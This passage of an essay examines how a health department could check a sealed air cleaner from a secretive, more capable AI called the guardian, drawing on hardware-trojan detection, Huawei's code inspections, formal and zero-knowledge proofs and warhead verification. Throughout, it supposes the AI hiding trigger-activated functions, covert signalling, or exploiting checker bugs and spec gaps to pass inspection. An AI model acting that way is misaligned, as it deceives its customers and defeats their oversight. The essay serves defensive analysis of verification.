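The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. (The figure in the university's announcement is "more than 1.5 million", possibly because it leaves out the filler.) All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. There were also 517 false alarms, which were a large majority of the alarms but a tiny fraction of the cells. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, of which seven were real changes. A person can look through 367 pictures in an afternoon, so the false alarms are more a nuisance than an obstacle. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms, and on the smallest chip a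 single speck could cover a whole row of cells.

Puschner's team expected that a cleaner room and a better microscope would help with the newest chips. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images in 2026 to test this. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell into a more reliable picture, and found every planted change. But they also found that some cells with different functions look almost or exactly alike in images of this kind, and these pairs were most common on the 28 nm chip. Sharper pictures would not distinguish them, though more elaborate imaging might distinguish some at a much higher cost.

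A designer can avoid the confusable cells. When Dorschel and colleagues tried this on a 28 nm design, the chip grew by 0.013 per cent. An honest designer can therefore make a chip much easier to check with almost no increase in size, but an inspector who receives a finished design has to take whatever cells it contains.

Inspection of this kind also destroys the chip. The customer can examine a few chips and use the others, but *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a dishonest foundry might have altered only part of the batch. A clean sample is therefore only statistical evidence about the rest. X-ray methods leave the chip intact, but the ones with enough resolution need a particle accelerator.

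Some engineers would prefer to make tampering impossible by arranging the layout so that it leaves no room for a trojan. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested this approach in a contest using a 7 nm process. Four competing teams, with 23 designers in total, strengthened a set of layouts, and three attackers tried to insert trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Even the most carefully optimised layouts kept some weakness that the attackers could exploit. This suggests that customers will still need inspection, although the contest took place on layout files, before any manufacturing, and so did not test whether an inspector with a microscope would have caught the changes afterwards.

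### Doing without the reference

Many buyers have no layout file to compare with, because they buy processors off the shelf and the manufacturer keeps the design secret. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such parts make up around 98 per cent of the microelectronics in defence equipment. Using a clean chip as the reference instead is difficult because, as Knechtel and colleagues note, a customer who distrusts the foundry has no reason to believe that any of its chips are clean.

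Several groups have therefore looked for ways to find trojans without a reference. Hasan and colleagues try to narrow the search for the trigger. They reason that whoever plants a trojan will tie it to a rare event inside the processor, since otherwise it would go off during ordinary use. If testers could make all the rare events happen, they would probably set off the trojan too.

The buyer cannot see inside the processor to learn which events are rare. But processors with the same instruction set, the published list of commands that programmers use, have much in common. So Hasan and colleagues took an openly published processor design, ran ordinary programs on it in simulation, and recorded how often each internal signal changed or took its less common value. They counted a signal as rare if this happened in no more than 5 per cent of clock cycles. A language model then wrote short test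 programs to provoke each rare event, and rewrote any that failed to do so.

They tried the finished programs on two other processors. The programs set off 253 of the 304 rarest signals on one and 86 of 101 on the other, about five in six in each case. When they required combinations of events, as a more cautious attacker might, the share set off ranged from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the part of the processor.

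This is much better than trying inputs at random, but one rare signal in six never fired. A tester could also set off a trojan without noticing it. Hasan and colleagues worked in simulation, where they could watch every signal, but someone testing a real chip would see only its outputs and might miss a payload that quietly leaked a key. Their method also needs a looser kind of reference, namely a public instruction set and an open design that resembles the hidden one. These may not exist for a machine that only the guardian knows how to make.

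In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) compare recordings from a single chip with one another. A working circuit gives off faint electromagnetic signals, which change when extra circuitry switches on. They hold a probe over the chip and record these signals each time it processes an input. They turn each recording into a picture of which frequencies were present at which moments, use a neural network to pick out its main features, and use a statistical program to sort the recordings into groups. If nearly all the recordings fall into one group, the chip passes. A second, clearly separate group suggests that the chip sometimes did something else.

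They tested this on one encryption circuit, adding four trojans in turn, and the recordings fell into clearly separate groups. In one run, however, the experimenters knew the trigger and supplied it, so the trojan was active for about half of the 1,000 inputs. To avoid mistaking noise for a trojan, their software ignores groups that contain fewer than 2 to 5 per cent of the recordings. Their decision rule clears a chip unless roughly a fifth of its recordings look abnormal. A trojan that stays inactive throughout the test produces nothing to record. The method also treats the largest group as the chip's proper behaviour, so it would miss an unwanted function that ran all the time.

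If the buyer has the design but no clean version of it, software trained on circuits in which researchers have marked the malicious parts can look for suspicious circuitry. Published scores for these detectors are often high. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, suspected that the scores were inflated, because a widely used collection of examples contains many trojans inserted into the same few circuits. A detector may therefore be tested on circuits that were also in its training data.

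Xiao and colleagues trained two common types of detector, which found 85 and 94 per cent of the malicious components when tested in the usual way. When tested only on families of circuits left out of the training, the detectors found 39 and 55 per cent. The researchers had only five families to work with, which they say is too few for a general estimate. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt that such a detector would be reliable on the guardian's work, which would probably resemble nothing in the training examples.

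### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

Britain has long experience of inspecting products from a supplier it does not trust. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei became a large supplier to British networks, and the government has always regarded it as a higher risk, according to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff, who must pass the same vetting as members of the intelligence services, study Huawei's equipment and its source code, the text that programmers write and software converts into machine instructions.

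Huawei owns and funds the centre. A parliamentary committee wanted GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff, but a UK Government review kept them inside the company, mainly so that they would have full access to equipment, code and design teams. That is far more access than the guardian could give anybody. To protect the staff's independence, the government set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the accountants Ernst & Young check every year that Huawei's headquarters is not interfering. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* lists 24 evaluations of single products and five of whole network installations during 2020, by a staff of 39.

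The board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, it was satisfied that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in a document confusingly titled the *2017 Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" of this, although it found that the centre had done its technical work properly. The following year, it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks could be contained in the long term.

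*UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (The Register, 2018) reported that "shortcomings in Huawei's engineering processes" had shaken the board's confidence. The inspectors had not caught Huawei planting a backdoor. When the board found further defects a year later, Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it had ruled out interference by the Chinese state as their cause.

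Bad engineering undermines inspection even when nobody intends harm, because an attacker can use an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one. In 2019, the centre found critical weaknesses in equipment that connects customers to the network, which the board attributed to "particularly poor code quality". Huawei rewrote some of the code, and during 2020 it fixed every weakness that the centre had reported. Yet the board saw no overall improvement in quality that year. Fixing known faults gives little assurance if the same engineering practices keep producing new ones, and inspectors could easily mistake a deliberate weakness in such code for another accident.

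The inspectors also needed to know that they were reading the right code. A telephone exchange runs machine instructions made from source code, so a supplier could in principle show inspectors one program and ship another. The NCSC therefore wanted to be able to link the source code at Banbury to the products in British networks and to account for any differences, a property called binary equivalence. In 2020, the centre's tenth year, Huawei met this standard for eight versions of its products, and it undertook to do so for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from that December. Like the microscope in Bochum, the check establishes only that two things match. The inspectors still had to read the source code to judge whether it was safe.

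In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's use of American technology, and the NCSC concluded that it and the centre might no longer be able to provide enough assurance for some products, presumably because Huawei would have to rebuild them with unfamiliar parts. It advised operators to stop buying those products. In July the government committed itself to removing Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports. The government has since moved further towards excluding suppliers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposals from August 2026 that would let ministers ban a supplier from energy, water, transport and health as well, without naming it in public.

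The centre was still useful. It found serious weaknesses and got them repaired, and the board said so when the centre could not vouch for something. A supplier may also be less inclined to hide anything in its code if it knows somebody will read it. But 39 specialists with the source code and a decade of practice could offer only limited assurance about telephone equipment, so a health department should not expect to do better with a sealed box.

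### When the guardian wrote the design

Suppose the guardian removed the seal, gave the health department a complete design for the air cleaner, and let inspectors take apart as many boxes as they liked.

Inspection would let the department confirm that the boxes it opened matched the design, and so that nobody had tampered with them on the way from the guardian's factory. It could also use boxes from the classroom trial as the reference for later deliveries, so that the trial's results would apply to those too. Inspectors could check that the new boxes had the same parts in the same places without knowing how the boxes worked.

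None of these checks would detect a function that the guardian had hidden in the design. It would be in the design file, in the boxes that passed the trial and in every box delivered afterwards, so the inspectors would report a perfect match. Puschner and colleagues state that their method assumes the original layout is "benign and free of backdoors". In their experiment, the chips were exactly what the designer had ordered, and the planted changes were in the layout files. Their software found places where chip and file differed, but it could not determine which of the two was wrong. If one person had made the same change to both, the software would not have detected it.

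So the inspectors would have to judge the design itself. Chip engineers do this, and according to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, careful analysis of the design can uncover trojans added at that stage. Reviewers of a processor know what it is for and roughly what it should contain, so circuitry with no apparent purpose stands out. The department's inspectors would not know how the air cleaner cleaned the air, so they would not know what it should contain, and much of it would appear to have no purpose.

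The guardian might well write tidier code than Huawei did, which would remove the board's main complaint. But the code could still do something other than what the guardian claimed, and it might be harder to inspect than the code at Banbury, which human engineers wrote. The guardian also could not relax its rules to allow this kind of inspection, because inspectors who understood the design well enough to vouch for it would have learned the secret.

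## The view that the maker should supply a proof

The department's inspectors would not need to understand the guardian's design if the guardian could prove that the design was safe. People who favour this approach want every product to come with a mathematical proof that a simple computer program can check. They accept that the guardian would be far cleverer than its customers, but argue that nobody, however clever, can prove a false statement.

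### Hard to find, easy to check

Formal proofs are an unusually clear example of work that is easier to check than to do. A formal proof is a list of statements, each either a starting assumption or derived from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. Finding a proof can take years, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. Checking one only requires confirming that every statement obeys the rules, which a computer can do without interpreting the statements.

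*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds a safety proposal on this difference. An AI may write a product's software and search for a proof that the software meets its specification. People control the specification, with AI help, and the AI is not allowed to write the checker. A checker can be short enough for a programmer to read in an afternoon. The one for Metamath, a system that can express nearly all of mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People could then use software from an AI they did not trust, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

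In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from software to its effects on the world. They ask for a safety specification, a verifier (their word for the checker) and a world model, a mathematical description of how the product affects its surroundings. For the air cleaner, the world model would describe rooms, air, viruses and people. The specification might limit the ozone that anyone breathes, and the verifier would check a proof that the cleaner keeps to that limit in every situation the model allows. If certainty isn't possible, the proof can instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

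Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The bridge example comes from engineering, which London contrasted with medicine. That contrast suggests that proofs will be most useful for products that depend on well-understood physics, and less useful for those that act on the human body.

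### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. In this method, the receiver of a program publishes a safety rule, the maker attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and the receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula and his supervisor Peter Lee first applied the method to small programs that sort network traffic deep inside an operating system, where a program that read the wrong part of memory could do serious damage.

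Suppose the air cleaner's fan may break apart above 3,000 revolutions per minute, and the guardian supplies this program to control it:

```
speed = requested
if speed > 3000:
    speed = 3000
set_fan(speed)
```

The specification is that the fan never receives a speed above 3,000, whatever speed is requested. The department's software works out from the program what the guardian has to prove. If the request is above 3,000, the fan receives 3,000, so the guardian must show that 3,000 is no more than 3,000. Otherwise the fan receives the request itself, which the program has already checked is no more than 3,000. Both statements are obviously true, and the guardian's proof takes two lines. The proof covers every possible request, whereas trying each one would take centuries if the request is a 64-bit number, as it would for the trigger of a hardware trojan.

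Suppose the guardian adds a line that runs the fan at 9,000 when the request is exactly 7,391,204. The guardian would then have to prove that 9,000 is no more than 3,000, which is impossible. The checker therefore rejects the program without anyone having to guess the secret number, which is an advantage over black-box tests. But the guardian could instead add a line that blinks a coded message on a status light when the program receives the secret number. That program would pass, because the specification covers only the fan.

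Proofs about useful programs are much longer. The developers of seL4, a small operating system core of about 9,000 lines, spent roughly 20 person-years on its proof, and this effort is the main reason that few programs have one. AI is quickly reducing that effort. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, Tegmark among them, published a set of 12,504 formal specifications and asked ordinary language models to write programs that met them, with proofs. The models succeeded with 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, a programming language that does much of the proving automatically, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. AI systems produced Lean proofs of open research problems in 2026, so the rates are probably much higher now. A failure is also fairly harmless, because the department does not run a program that the guardian cannot prove safe.

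It is much harder to prove anything about neural networks than about ordinary programs. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, notes that safety-critical equipment may have to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use neural networks to discover methods, and then turn the methods into ordinary code. Tegmark describes a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers, and converted the network's method into a Python program. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. Nobody has done this for a large network, so if the air cleaner depended on one, the guardian would have to find a way to do it.

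### Accepting a proof before understanding it

The proposal asks people to rely on a proof they have not understood. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and mathematicians had to decide whether to rely on such a proof.

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. There are *n* switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions, each mentioning three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 switches is about 10³⁰. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps. This exponent grows more slowly than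 *n*, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps, whatever *c* is.

OpenAI released the result with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Two days later, Lance Fortnow, a specialist in this field, discussed it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. He had not verified the proof himself, but wrote that it was "safe to assume" that the hypothesis was "toast". He had evidence besides the Lean check, since Anthropic had released its own proof and two other researchers had already posted simpler versions. Yuen relied more heavily on Lean in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, written after an AI proved a theorem that he had proved only in a weaker form in 2016. He presumed that the AI's proof was right because a Lean version reportedly existed, and expected to need time to digest it.

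Someone still had to check that Lean had verified the right theorem. Gasarch had raised this worry eight days before the announcement, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He worried less about bugs in Lean than about mistranslation, which could leave Lean with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Szeider made this check for the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a day, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He assessed only the statement that Lean had verified, not the proof, and found that the statement correctly expressed the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than in OpenAI's paper.

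Tegmark and Omohundro recommend this division of labour, and it worked here. One expert could check the statement in a day because it was short and used ideas that the field had known for decades. Not every statement is so easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step that he left out of his written proof because it was so obvious, but that would be complicated to express in Lean. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof in the area he had thought so difficult. An AI can evidently do the tedious part, but a person must still be able to read the final statement and check that it means what it should.

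Szeider also worked out that OpenAI's algorithm just tries all the settings for every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but a reader could wrongly expect a faster program from it. A health department could misread a proof about an air cleaner in the same way.

People soon understood the proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after the announcements. This was possible because the proofs were public, but the guardian could not publish its proof.

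### How a proof can stay secret

An ordinary proof about the air cleaner's software would reveal the software, because the proof has to deal with every line of the code. Even if no person could follow the program, another AI might. The guardian would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The following year, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to make a zero-knowledge version of any proof that a computer can check quickly.

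Their method uses a complicated map. Suppose the guardian knows how to colour it with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, and wants to convince an inspector of this without showing the colouring.

1. The guardian shuffles the three colours at random, perhaps turning every red region blue and every blue region green. It then seals the colour of each region in a separate envelope.
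2. The inspector picks two neighbouring regions at random.
3. The guardian opens those two envelopes. If the colours match, the inspector rejects the claim.
4. If they differ, the guardian destroys all the envelopes, shuffles the colours again, and the two of them start another round.

If the guardian is lying, at least one pair of neighbours must have the same colour. On a map with 100 borders, the inspector has at least a one in 100 chance of picking such a pair in each round. The chance that a lying guardian goes undetected for 2,000 rounds is at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. The inspector learns nothing about the colouring, because each round reveals only two different colours in random order, which the inspector could have made up alone. Since the guardian shuffles the colours every time, the inspector cannot work out the colouring by combining several rounds.

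A computer can turn the question "does this statement have a proof of at most a million lines?" into a question about colouring a certain enormous map, and anyone who has the proof can work out the colouring. So the guardian could publish a sealed copy of its software and show in zero knowledge that the sealed program meets the specification.

Early tools for this exist, although they use more efficient mathematics than the map. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, which lets someone show that they have a Lean proof of a public statement without revealing the proof. One intended use was to let the owner of a secret program show that it is safe. Given up to four and a half minutes per theorem, zkPi handled 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in its main mathematical library. A proof about a guardian's software would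 presumably be far longer than most of these.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Arms inspectors face a physical version of this problem. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each wants to know that the other is destroying real ones, but neither will let a foreign inspector see how its warheads are built. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to show that two objects are the same without revealing what is in them.

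The inspector first needs a genuine warhead as a reference, and might get one by choosing at random among the missiles that the host country has ready for use. The host then presents another object that it claims is a warhead of the same type. A machine fires neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. By themselves these counts would form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. So before the test the host secretly loads the detectors with a negative of that picture, with higher starting counts where a genuine warhead blocks more neutrons. If the object is genuine, the starting and new counts add up to about the same total everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank. If something inside is missing or different, a pattern appears.

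A dishonest host could load a negative that suits a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the other object. A host with a fake needs one set to suit the reference and the other to suit the fake, so each toss has an even chance of putting them the wrong way round. After ten repetitions, the host's chance of escaping detection is one in 1,024. The detectors contain tiny drops of liquid that neutrons turn into visible bubbles, so they have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

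Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the method in 2016, using blocks of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. Blocks in the right arrangement gave a blank result, and when the researchers rearranged them, the result revealed the change. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian, also using stand-ins for warheads, demonstrated a related gamma-ray technique that can distinguish isotopes of the same element, which a cheat might otherwise swap.

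With a test of this kind, the department could check later deliveries of air cleaners against those from the classroom trial without breaking the seals or revealing the design. The test would have to be much finer than the 2016 experiment, which could not have detected a changed transistor.

An arms inspector can trust a warhead taken from a missile because the host country relies on that missile for its defence. The guardian doesn't rely on any of its air cleaners in this way, so the department would still have no reason to trust the reference.

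### When the prover is stronger than the checker

A proof system is sound if it rejects false claims, whoever makes them. In the map game with real envelopes, the guardian has to seal the colours before the inspector chooses, and intelligence doesn't help it predict a fair roll of the dice. Even with unlimited computing power, the guardian would have at most a one in 500 million chance of getting away with a lie. Computer scientists call this very strong form of soundness statistical soundness. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and three colleagues, proved that a modest computer can use this kind of checking on claims about problems far too hard for it to solve, such as which player can force a win at the board game Hex on a very large board.

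The guardian and the department would exchange files, though, so instead of an envelope the guardian sends a scrambled number that stands for a colour, and later sends the key that unscrambles it. No scheme of this kind can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If each scrambled number can stand for only one colour, somebody with enough computing power could try every key and read the secret. If it can stand for several colours, nobody can read the secret, but a guardian with enough computing power could find a second key and change the colour after the inspector has chosen.

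The department should insist on the kind in which each number stands for only one colour, because the guardian is the stronger party. This puts the secret at risk, since anyone who kept a copy of the messages might be able to read them years later with a better computer or method. The guardian might refuse for that reason.

Many practical systems give up statistical soundness for another reason, to save space. They shrink the proof of a very long calculation to perhaps a few hundred bytes, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second. When proofs are this short, convincing proofs of false statements exist. The systems are safe only if nobody can find one, and cryptographers believe this is so because finding one would mean solving an unsolved mathematical problem. The proofs zkPi produces are of this kind. Assuming that nobody can find such a proof is reasonable when the prover is a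 bank or a software company, but much less so when it is a guardian far better at mathematics than everyone who has tried the problem.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this a practical concern, because outsiders cannot tell whether any zero-knowledge system depends on the affected mathematics. A cautious department would choose a system based on the same kind of mathematics as the post-quantum standards. But a guardian might find weaknesses in that too, and if it wanted to deceive people, it would not announce them.

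The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a belief that a problem was hard, and researchers had built on it for 27 years. Its refutation does not break any encryption, for the reason Szeider gives, but it shows that specialists can be wrong about what is hard and that an AI may be the first to find the error.

A sound method also needs a checker without bugs. Gasarch expects people to find some bugs in Lean, and a guardian that found one first could use it to get a false proof accepted. This is a good reason to keep checkers as small as Metamath's and to run each proof through several checkers written by different people. That takes some extra work, but people know how to do it.

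### Naming every harm

A sound proof shows only that the product meets its specification. The maker of the chlorofluorocarbons in old refrigerators could have proved that they would not poison anyone or catch fire, but nobody would have thought to include the ozone layer in the specification.

Gaps in a specification might cause no trouble with an honest maker's product, but a dishonest guardian would look for them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally goes along with safety can stop doing so once a capable system is trying to score well on it. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate before anyone can rely on it.

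Supporters of this view suggest writing specifications that demand more than safety requires. The department could list what the air cleaner may do and forbid everything else. The box may take in air and give out a little warmth, a quiet hum, and air that contains nothing new. It may not send or receive radio signals, and its light may show only green or red. This rules out the blinking message. A similar rule that nothing may ever escape from a refrigerator would have prevented the damage to the ozone layer. This is the best answer to the problem because nobody has to foresee each harm.

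The proof does not cover harm from behaviour that the specification permits. If children who spend ten years in very clean air turn out to fight infections less well, the box will have harmed them while fully meeting its specification. A medicine is a harder case still, because it has to do something new in the body to work.

Narrow specifications are already practical. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can enter without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain named pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro go much further and imagine synthesisers that run only with a proof that the DNA is safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of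 the genetic material in the human body does, so they can't write down which sequences would disturb it.

A specification can at least be public even if the product is secret. Doctors, parents and rival engineers could all read the department's list and look for omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues hope people will do this for AI systems generally, and they also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications. The department should get that help from a system other than the guardian.

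### Getting the biology right

The main sceptical argument against formal verification as a route to AI safety is that proofs are about symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out certain design errors in the electronics that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, because the proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. No drone, car or DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

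Sceptics add that biology is too complicated to model precisely. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with almost all its unnecessary genes removed. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex than that bacterium. A model also needs data about its starting point. When scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, roughly a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Even Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

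They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong on any one day is at most ε, and the proof covers *n* days. Then the specification will hold throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for ten years is 99.6 per cent. If ε is one in a thousand, it is only 2.6 per cent. The formula shows how good the model has to be, but somebody still has to estimate ε, and the proof doesn't help with that.

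They also reply that every way of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them. This is fair, since a classroom trial assumes that next winter will resemble this one, and nobody has to write that down. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Gaps in biology are a much larger risk for an air cleaner. The risk from new physics is small because present theories describe ordinary matter extremely well, and a specification can require the product to stay within the conditions where they hold.

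They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. Sceptics answer that an AI able to supply such models would arrive too late to help, and Tegmark and Omohundro raise the same concern about part of their own plan. The reply fits the guardian well, because that AI already exists and presumably has an excellent model of airborne infection.

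But the department could not use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to understand and audit a world model, because a proof based on a false one is worthless. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the air cleaner's software, but the inspectors have to see the statement the guardian is proving, including what it assumes about viruses and lungs. Any assumptions that go beyond what biologists already know are part of the knowledge the guardian is keeping secret. If the guardian hid them, the department would learn only that the box is safe according to a theory it had never seen. So the guardian can usefully prove only what follows from public science. That might include limits on ozone, noise and radio signals, but probably not that nobody will catch an infection.

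### Matching the box to the proof

The department would also need to know that the box in front of it was the one the proof described. Even an unintended mismatch can be serious. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. In many memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. A proof about a program normally assumes that data change only when the program changes them.

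Tegmark and Omohundro describe a more deliberate trick, which they call "demonically clever". Researchers added a tiny capacitor to a chip's design, and it stored a little charge each time the chip carried out a certain rare instruction. After enough repetitions in quick succession, the charge opened a backdoor. A proof about the chip's logic would miss this, because the logical description doesn't include the capacitor.

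Sceptics conclude that any proof about a physical product would need constant, thorough inspection, and would therefore be much harder for outsiders to check than a mathematical proof. Supporters reply that engineers can design hardware from the start to be easy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that run only programs with a valid proof, in casings that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. They admit that nobody can yet rigorously prove that a physical device matches its mathematical description, and list this among the problems they want others to solve.

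People could avoid much of the difficulty by building the hardware themselves. The guardian would supply only a program, with a zero-knowledge proof, and the program would run in an air cleaner whose fan, filters and lamps came from an ordinary factory. The department's engineers could then limit what the program could do by leaving out the radio and choosing a motor that could not exceed 3,000 revolutions per minute. Running the program without exposing it would still require a sealed chip, but people would have designed the chip. This would work if the guardian's secret was a better way of controlling familiar parts, but the guardian would have to build the hardware if the secret was a new material or a new way of destroying viruses.

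## The view that products should be limited and checked by independent parties

Besides checking a product more thoroughly through trials, inspection and proofs, people could make it easier to check. For example, the health department could build the air cleaner's hardware itself and take only a program from the guardian. On this view, customers should refuse designs that nobody can assess. They should accept a product only if something people understand limits the harm it could do, and they should ask several independent checkers whether the limit holds.

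### Four limits and what they cost

The strictest rule is to accept only designs that are simple enough to understand or of a familiar type that people know how to check. This would rule out the sealed air cleaner, along with most of what makes a guardian worth having. Outside mathematics, if human reviewers can fully assess a design, human engineers could often have produced it, given time.

Under a milder rule, the department would need to know the worst harm a product could do, but not how the product works. If it knew that a bad air cleaner could injure only the people in one room, it could weigh that risk as it does others.

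The most important limit is on self-replication. In a chapter published by the Foresight Institute, Ralph Merkle proposes special regulation only for systems that can copy themselves. His view is reasonable because such systems can multiply quickly. If a device and all its descendants copied themselves once a day, there would be more than a billion after a month, while ten thousand ordinary air cleaners would remain ten thousand. A ban on self-replication has a drawback, though, because spreading can be useful. Oral polio vaccine contains a weakened virus that multiplies in the gut and can pass to other people, immunising some of them. Where few people are vaccinated, the virus has occasionally regained the ability to paralyse.

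The criterion also has to cover whatever a product gives off. An air cleaner that cannot copy itself could still release a germ that can. The department could cover the outlet with an ordinary filter fine enough to catch any germ, without knowing anything about the box. But a filter that good would clean the room's air without the box, so an ordinary safeguard can make a product redundant when both do the same job.

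A ban on communication rules out remote commands, spying and coordinated action by thousands of boxes. The department can enforce it with a metal enclosure and a filter on the power cable, but it then loses remote repairs and fault reports. The ban does not stop a clock inside the box from setting off a hidden function, and it cannot close channels the product needs to work. An air cleaner has to take in air, for example, so somebody could trigger the function by releasing a trace of an unusual chemical.

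Keeping the scale small limits the number of victims. If the city installed 500 boxes in classrooms of 30, at most 15,000 pupils would be in the room with one. A permanent cap would also block a hidden function that activates only once most hospitals depend on the boxes. The drawback is that everyone else goes without, and some products, such as a treatment for the atmosphere, have no small version. Limiting the size of each box achieves much less, since a person could have carried either half of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium.

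The department would also want to be able to remove the boxes, so it would have to maintain the old ventilation and pay for two systems. Requiring that products be removable rules out anything people cannot undo, including most vaccines and any permanent change to a patient's genes. Removal also helps only if somebody notices the harm in time.

### A bus inside a mountain

Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, has tried to limit a product it already had. In the summer of 2025 it tested two electric buses in what Bus-News describes as an isolated mountain facility at Sandvika, to find out whether the buses' cameras could transmit pictures and whether a manufacturer could affect a bus remotely. One bus was new and came from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, which has about 850 buses in Norway according to EVMagz. The other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

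The cameras had no internet connection. Unlike the Dutch bus, the Chinese one could receive software updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the manufacturer, Yutong, could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or disable it, but Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so.

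Yutong denied that it could do this, saying in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that updates needed the operator's approval and affected only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* attributed the risk to over-the-air updates, which other modern buses also use, rather than to the country of origin.

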